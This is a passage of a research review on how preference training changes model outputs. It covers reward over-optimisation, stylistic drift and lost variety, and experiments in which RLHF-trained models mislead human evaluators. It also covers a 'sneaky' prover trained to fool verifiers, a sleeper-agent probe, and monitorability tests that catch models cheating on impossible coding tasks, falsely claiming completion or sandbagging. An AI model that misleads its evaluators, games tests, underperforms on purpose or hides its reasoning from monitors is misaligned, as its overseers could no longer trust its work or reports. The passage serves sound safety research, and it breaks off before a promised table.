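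With β = 1, the model uses the familiar style 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.5 the share is 69%, and with β = 0.1 it is 98%. Even a preference of 52% becomes a share of 69% when β = 0.1. The model can therefore use one style almost all the time even though raters prefer the other style 40% of the time, because the objective rewards a higher average score rather than a match with the split in raters' preferences.

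A bias towards typicality has a further consequence, which *Verbalized Sampling* derives by putting its two-part reward into the same formula. If several answers are equally useful, and training starts from the base model, then the optimum is proportional to

base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. For example, if three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, γ = 5 changes these to 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

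The measured α does not show that γ is near 5 in practice, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token answer, an estimated α of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula, which gives a γ of about 1.06 when β = 0.1. On these figures, typicality bias would sharpen the distribution of one-line jokes considerably more than that of essays, and other causes would have to contribute to make long answers nearly identical.

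### Over-optimising a reward model

Amplification does harm when the reward model's score diverges from the quality it should predict. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where real quality stops improving. This follows from the same formula. In the made-up example below, a model can give a terse answer with a real value of 1, a clear and complete one worth 2, or a padded one worth 0.5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the padded answer a 3, perhaps because raters rarely saw such extreme padding and usually liked longer answers.

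| | Terse | Clear | Padded | Average score | Average real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 2.88 | 0.67 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly shifts probability from terse answers to clear ones. As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising while the real value falls below its starting level, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline. The reward model misjudged an answer that the language model originally gave 2% of the time, so a check on typical outputs would probably have missed the error.

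Lambert describes something similar in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. Developers used preference training to make large gains on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model, without matching gains on Arena. An April 2024 paper reported that a 7-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4, which Lambert does not take as evidence of comparable ability. The maintainers of AlpacaEval and of WildBench, a similar test, added corrections for response length. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO improved their model's results in human preference evaluation but lowered its benchmark scores.

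These cases show that approval and other kinds of performance can move in opposite directions. They are weaker evidence about the cause, since narrow training data could also damage a model's mathematics or coding. Developers can respond by choosing among several versions of a model. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 team preferred a version with better scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that model judges rated highest on chat.

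### Model text compared with human text

Because human raters reward text they like, one might expect models trained on their ratings to write like people. Reinhart and colleagues tested whether models' writing resembles human writing, using 12,000 English texts that ranged from academic articles and news to fiction and podcast transcripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with the author's next 500 words. They used software to count 66 grammatical and rhetorical features defined by the linguist Douglas Biber. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained in the main collection.

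GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often, nominalisations (nouns like "development" made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often, and phrases joined by words like "and" 1.9 times as often. It used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also used participles and nominalisations more than people did, whereas the base versions used most features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

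Vocabulary also shifted. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human text did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, regardless of genre. The base models had different oddities. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. Base models' grammar may be more human, but that does not necessarily make their texts better.

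A simple classifier using the grammatical features usually distinguished an instruction-tuned model's text from a human's with 93 to 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the Llama base models. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning itself introduced much of the difference. The comparison supports this conclusion for Llama 3, whose base and instruction-tuned versions share their pretraining, but it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. Reinhart and colleagues also mention research linking the same dense, noun-heavy features to human judgements of linguistic mastery. This link would explain how raters could move a model away from human norms by consistently picking the answer that sounded more accomplished.

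Other measurements mostly agree. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. Sampling also affected the results. GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode matched human style very well with the usual amount of randomness but very badly with none. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises that benchmark, adds that there is no single "AI language", because the way models differ from human writing depends on the model and the genre.

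### Markdown and em dashes

Training can make a stylistic feature more or less common, depending on the developer. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five developers for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, first without further instructions and then with a request for flowing prose and no Markdown. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

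| Text | No further instructions | Told to avoid Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12) | |

Freeburg theorises that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from Markdown in their pretraining data, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. To test the second step, he compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote 4 em dashes and 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words, while the tuned model wrote no em dashes and 5 Markdown features in 9,241 words. Meta's post-training therefore seems to have reduced both. The opposite happened under DPO to Tülu 3, which also started from a Llama 3.1 base model.

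Each version produced only ten essays, so a total of four em dashes could easily come from one or two of them. Markdown counts were also unstable. The same tuned model produced 1.91 Markdown features per 1,000 words in the main experiment but about 0.5 in this one, where Freeburg ran a compressed copy on his own computer. He had no before-and-after comparison for the OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models, so their high rates show only that the finished models differ. It is plausible that their developers' post-training amplified em dash use, and the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 at least suggests that a developer can change such a habit between models. Several rates also fall within the range of the human essays, so the em dash is a poor test of whether a person wrote a particular text.

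### Loss of variety across answers

Raters compare two answers to a prompt at a time, which doesn't penalise a model for giving the same answer to everyone who asks. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates the result with a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and made the same pun about the coffee getting mugged each time.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on prompts that call for an even choice among options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the favourite and the next option exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. No randomness setting available to users could even out that gap.

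Some convergence is welcome on factual questions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which, after preference training, all answers to the same question fell into one cluster of meaning for 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. A model that always gave the same true answer would also produce this result, so the figure doesn't show whether the answers lost variety or became more consistent.

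Researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's story experiment, most of the change came during SFT. Average surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 24.9% after SFT for Zephyr's stories and by 9.2% for OLMo-2's. DPO did not lower Zephyr's figure further. The two studies measured different things, and individual stories can become more predictable while the set of stories stays varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data. Specific habits can also come directly from the training texts. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

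Changing the request restores much of the missing variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, each with its probability, instead of one answer at a time. On a scale where 100 is the greatest possible difference in meaning, average diversity rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Asking for five jokes at once without probabilities already achieved 58.8, so the probabilities added little there.

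The tuned models could evidently still produce the alternatives that they almost never gave when asked directly. But a network that post-training had reorganised could produce the same texts, so this doesn't show that post-training left the base model's knowledge intact and changed only which answer it gives.

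## Experiments that train for approval or for checkability

To test whether training a model on raters' choices makes people better or worse at catching its mistakes, researchers train a model on a particular reward, show people its output from before and after training, and compare their verdicts with known answers. Records of the raters' choices can't show this effect on their own.

### Training for approval

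In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every available test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

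The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, with reinforcement learning after SFT. For reading, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and one fitted to users' votes on Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

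Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, far too little to read it all. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. Each task used 250 questions.

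| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while true correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

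Careless evaluation doesn't explain the result either. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71 to 90% of the evaluators made more errors judging the trained model's output, so a few gullible people can't account for the effect.

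Wen and colleagues also found that, before reinforcement learning, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing.

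The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Training for approval led people to accept more errors, both by making arguments smoother and by making code harder to follow.

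As a control, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the models on true correctness, then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness increased, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the original, imperfect rewards caused the problem.

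### A dispute over the missing story

With the Arena-based reward, the reading model was right about 52% of the time before reinforcement learning and about 50% afterwards. It chose between two answers, so both results were close to chance.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a likely reason in the code. It cut each prompt off after 482 tokens, so the model received only the beginning of a long story. GPT-4o judged 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

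They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward and Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. Both the language model and the reward model now received the full story, and the language model reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story matters a great deal. They add that the original problem had already disappeared in this version, because accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, which could still be true of a model whose accuracy stays near chance.

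The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, with a reply from the original team. The team argues that many developers cut off long texts to save computing power, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long sources. The point about raters is reasonable. But when the language model can't see the story either, it can't earn reward by being right, and it can learn little except how to persuade. Developers would normally try to avoid that situation, and the original paper did not mention it. The reading result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

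The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations, so nobody knows how well people would judge the corrected reading model's output. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

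*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). This comparison measures the language of the responses, not readers' mistakes, so it supports only part of the argument.

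### Training for correctness alone

Rewarding correct answers is a natural alternative to rewarding imperfect approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects readers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school word problems, using a program that checked only the final answer. The model had already been trained on human-written mathematics.

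The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Eventually the solutions reached the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply.

The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different points in training and from the later experiments, and collected 15,983 verdicts. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and had to judge the whole solution instead of just the final answer. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. They could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions the model wrote before the training. They were slower and made noticeably more mistakes on solutions it wrote afterwards, especially for problems that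 the model itself often got wrong.

The time limit probably exaggerates the loss. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, and someone with ten minutes might check it without difficulty. But the later solutions were also hard to understand, and extra time would only partly fix that.

In the three-answer example, rewarding correctness left the ratio of clear to unreadable right answers unchanged. In this experiment, the reward may have indirectly favoured long, messy solutions, if solving a problem in several ways made the final answer more reliable. Only a small KL penalty in the reward would have pulled the model back towards readable solutions.

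### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then trained for correctness and checkability together, using a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the prover.

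Their definition of checkability requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is harder to achieve because the verifier must withstand a prover that is trying to deceive it. The researchers therefore train the same model in two roles, using a prompt to tell it either to be helpful and write correct solutions or to be sneaky and write wrong solutions that look correct.

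Each round begins by training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem. It learns to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the first round, the solutions come from the original prover. Later rounds add solutions from the helpful and sneaky provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.

The prover then trains against that verifier. For each problem and role, it writes a batch of solutions, and the software centres their verifier scores by subtracting the batch average. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1. One that scores above average gets its centred score as the reward if it suits the prover's role, and minus that score if it doesn't. The following made-up batch has centred scores of 2, 2, −1 and −3.

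| Solution | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong and convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

After each round, the researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restart both models from their original weights. The next verifier is therefore trained on the tricks that fooled the last one, and the next sneaky prover has to find new ones.

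Oddly, the reward would penalise the helpful prover by only 0.5 for a wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5, but penalises it by 1 for a right but unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold, but the proof assumes that a solution that suits the prover's role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't. A second reward that met this condition worked worse in practice. They suspect that under this second reward the two roles quickly developed recognisable styles, so the verifier could succeed by identifying the role without finding any errors. With the reward in the table, a small classifier could easily tell the roles apart by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

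### What changed from round to round

In every round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as right ones, but this took longer in later rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no new sneaky prover trained to attack a verifier a hundredth of its size succeeded within 8,000 steps.

The errors also became subtler. A first-round solution to a problem about three exams contains the errors 45 + 90 = 110 and 3 × 60 = 150. In a later round, a solution about painting an apartment adds up the areas correctly and explains each step, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons of paint instead of three.

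In a pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But the ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend.

The evidence for the helpful prover is stronger because it comes from the main study. Over successive rounds, the prover's solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. No human judged solutions during training, but the training could still benefit human readers.

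When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and the prover wrote poor, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say badly chosen training settings might explain these failures.

The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. This is the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly in the pilot study. The full game also requires known answers for training, and the researchers tested it only on school mathematics, so it is unclear how it would work for questions where experts disagree.

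### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. The comparison may overstate the loss, since the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

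Part of the legibility tax may arise because a model uses its chain of thought both to work out the answer and to explain it to a reader. Exploring several routes can help the model find the answer, but a reader usually wants one clear route. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system from small open models. They trained a solver for correctness and then froze its weights. A translator received the problem and the solver's text and wrote a new solution. Like Kirchner's prover, the translator had two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky one received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. A higher verifier score raised the faithful translator's reward when the solver was right and lowered it when the solver was wrong.

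On 1,024 test problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time before translation and 56.9% after. A prover trained in the ordinary game with the same kind of model reached only 22.3%. The translator therefore avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy, at least on this measure.

Kim and Lee point out another possible explanation for the gap. Their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator could build on a finished solution. If so, letting the prover reason in a scratch space first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator. They also observed that the translated solutions were shorter and better structured, but they didn't test them on people, so it isn't known whether readers would catch more errors.

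### Whether a translation explains the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, which was true in 99.8% of their test cases. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose a solver answers 24 because similar problems in its training data usually had that answer. The translator then writes a valid derivation of 24. Its answer matches the solver's and the verifier accepts the derivation, so the translator gets a high reward. The reader has good reason to believe the answer, but the derivation doesn't show how the solver reached it.

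This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, since a valid proof is valid however the solver found the result. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the solver on the next problem, because the shortcut will fail when the answer isn't 24, and a reader can't tell that from the derivation.

The translator may often reuse the solver's steps, because copying a valid argument is easier than inventing one, but Kim and Lee didn't measure how often it does. Even a step-by-step translation would reproduce only what the solver wrote, which may differ from how the solver reached its answer.

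A separate translator helps people who want to study the solver, because developers can leave the solver's working unchanged and keep it for inspection alongside the readable version. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model's working for readability might encourage the model to hide its intentions.

### Rival measures of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit. Emmons and colleagues instead had a language model grade how easily a person could follow the text. These measures could easily give different results, because fluency can make a false argument easier to follow but harder to check. In Wen's reading task, training made the arguments more coherent, which would probably have earned them better grades, but people made more mistakes about whether the arguments were right.

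Other researchers count features that tend to burden readers, such as length, repetition and changes of approach. These counts are easy to compute, but an answer with no reasoning would score very well on them.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose a measure called transfer utility. They give a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, let it continue, and record whether it reaches the correct answer. They repeat this with longer portions and average the results. If the portions are a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the text, the reasoning scores 50% when the weak model succeeds only with the last two, and 25% when it succeeds only with the whole text. A supplementary measure shows whether the weak model's first successes are spread along the text or bunched at one point, as they would be if the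 reasoning stated the answer at the start.

They applied these measures to about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weak models had roughly 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the best of the 12.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for avoiding repetition | Rank for transfer utility |
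| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The most accurate model, from OpenAI, wrote the least repetitive reasoning but gave the weak models little help. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 repeated itself often and helped them most. Across models and datasets, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with transfer utility (−0.39), but two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for transfer utility. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training, so this comparison, unlike Kirchner's experiment, can't show that training for accuracy causes the lower scores.

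Long texts tended to score better, and a text can help a weak model simply by mentioning the answer early. But the ranking remained fairly similar when the researchers adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.73 with the original) and when they used only portions in which the correct answer had not yet appeared (0.84 on average).

Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can find errors. In mathematics, it strongly predicted the share of the weak model's alarms that were justified, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for the models' own errors. Adjusting for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48. For the logic puzzles with inserted errors, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors found. For the science questions, the relationship disappeared after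 adjusting for length. A clear derivation is little help to a small model that doesn't know the relevant chemistry.

None of these experiments involved human readers. Kirchner and colleagues found that training for a small verifier can also help people, so it is plausible that reasoning with higher transfer utility is more useful to people too. But their results depended heavily on the verifier's size. People may also skim repetitive explanations that help a small model, so only a direct comparison with human readers could show whether Kimi-K2's reasoning is easier for people to check than OpenAI's.

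### Errors that a probe did not find

These experiments show that the choice of reward can change how well people judge a model's output, but they do not measure what happens inside the model. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned.

In Wen's experiments, a model that argued persuasively for a wrong answer may or may not have represented the right one internally. In the reading task, it often couldn't have worked out the right answer because the relevant part of the story was missing. In the programming task, a faulty program that passed simple tests may have been the best the model could write. People would be misled either way, but the model's output would conflict with its internal representation only if it represented the right answer.

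Wen and colleagues did examine the programming model's activations, using a probe. Earlier researchers had built a similar probe to catch a sleeper agent, a model trained to write faulty code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They compared the model's activations when it answered yes and no to a question about whether it was a helpful AI, then used the difference to detect faulty programs. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on the model trained with the two easiest tests, and it did little better than chance.

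The probe may have failed because the model didn't represent its programs as faulty, or because it represented the faults in a form that a probe based on yes-or-no answers about being helpful couldn't detect. The sleeper agent was easier to detect because its training had tied faulty code to a specific trigger, which probably left a distinctive pattern in its activations.

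## What training does to written reasoning

Developers can reward a reasoning model for its answer alone or for both its answer and its chain of thought. Outside researchers can't retrain a released model with a different reward, so most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models or versions of one model saved during training.

### DeepSeek's language reward

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained directly from a base model with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model separated its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The model became much better at mathematics, but DeepSeek reported that the model's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

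To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable chains of thought. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the question was in English and 380 of the 400 words in the reasoning were English, the reward would be 0.95. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people find reasoning in a single language easier to read.

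The reward covers only a small part of legibility, since a muddled argument in English receives the full reward. The small loss in performance might mean that switching languages helped the model reason, or it might be the usual result of training for two goals at once. DeepSeek measured the language of the text and the accuracy of the answers, but these measurements can't show whether the underlying computation changed.

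### Illegible reasoning

Mixing languages is a mild case of illegible reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not Claude, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor model graders could follow, then gave the final answer in readable prose. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

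Jose also tested whether the illegible parts of the reasoning mattered. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when he sampled repeated answers to the same questions, legible reasoning was neither more nor less likely to lead to a correct answer. The deletion test may also exaggerate the effect, since a chain of thought with pieces missing is unlike anything in the model's training data.

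Jose discusses several explanations, including a hidden code and vestigial tokens, which are left over from training. If a strange phrase happened to appear in many rewarded answers, training would make it more probable even though it contributed nothing.

Replacing a model's written reasoning with a paraphrase can reveal whether the wording hides a code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes this test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a limited group of customers. The model solved mathematics problems just as well with the paraphrase, so in that subject it apparently didn't depend on the exact wording. Anthropic also found that the model benefits slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the model seems to use some of those passes to work on the problem.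 Unreadable text might therefore help a little even if it encodes nothing. Anthropic considers this kind of computation much weaker than ordinary written reasoning, because the steps can't build on one another in the same way.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

Strange wording does not impair a monitor that can still find the information it needs, so OpenAI tests monitorability directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes 13 evaluations, in three designs, in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

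In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. They might add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, or include a patient's own diagnosis in a list of symptoms.

A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One problem gives the average lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the distance it travels before it decays, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three ways to solve it. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find one of those three ways in the model's reasoning.

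An outcome-property test uses tasks where the output shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the program still passes its tests, the model must have cheated. A monitor reading the model's reasoning should be able to detect this. In one such case the model wrote that its trick was "arguably cheating", while in another it used a trick to pass the tests without saying so.

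The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it doesn't flag. For example, a monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

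Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a particular answer came from the hint. Suppose a model guesses among four options and picks D in 25 of 100 runs. When a professor's hint points to D, the model follows it 80 times and guesses the other 20 times, which gives about 85 answers of D. The researchers see only the rise from 25 to 85, so they give the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 60 of the 85. But the hint actually caused 80 of those answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of them and still get full marks.

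Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the reasoning also did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer. But some behaviour did not show up in the reasoning. When the tools for a task were broken, for example, a model could claim to have finished, a lie so simple that it probably needs no reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports very low scores on Scruples, a test of whether a model sides with the user when it judges who was in the wrong in a personal story.

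OpenAI also tried asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something sketchy. This helped the monitor more when it could read the model's chain of thought about the follow-up question than when it saw only the answer to it. The reasoning may have been more informative because preference training rewards answers that users like, while OpenAI tries not to put strong pressure on the reasoning. The experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this.

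### Two large training runs

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability in model versions saved during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked drop in the middle of the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had only two runs.

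The average does not show that, during o3's training, scores fell on two sets of multiple-choice questions with hints and on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues think the multiple-choice scores fell because the model wrote less reasoning for those questions. A reward for the answer does little to preserve written reasoning when a model can answer without much of it.

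The decline on the sandbagging test was a measurement error. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they sampled the model 30 times per question with the intervention and 30 times without it, then kept the questions where the behaviour seemed more common with the intervention. But if the intervention has no effect, chance will make it look effective on about half of the questions, and the monitor is then penalised for missing an influence that doesn't exist.

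The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether to keep a question and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. After about step 600 of training, too few questions passed this filter for any score to be reliable. By then, the model had largely stopped responding to the incentive to sandbag, so there was little sandbagging left to disclose in its reasoning.

This removes one of the three declines but doesn't show what happens in longer runs. Guan and colleagues still expect reinforcement learning to compress reasoning in principle, especially if developers penalise length. Rewards for the final answer could also affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both.

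### Gains that depend on the training data

The early rise in monitorability isn't automatic either. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used RLVR to train two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They used different kinds of data, covering mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where the model has to satisfy explicit constraints on its answer. The rewards were only for accuracy and format.

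They measured g-mean² mainly with hints in the prompt. The table gives the average gain for the two models on tests in science, code and general knowledge.

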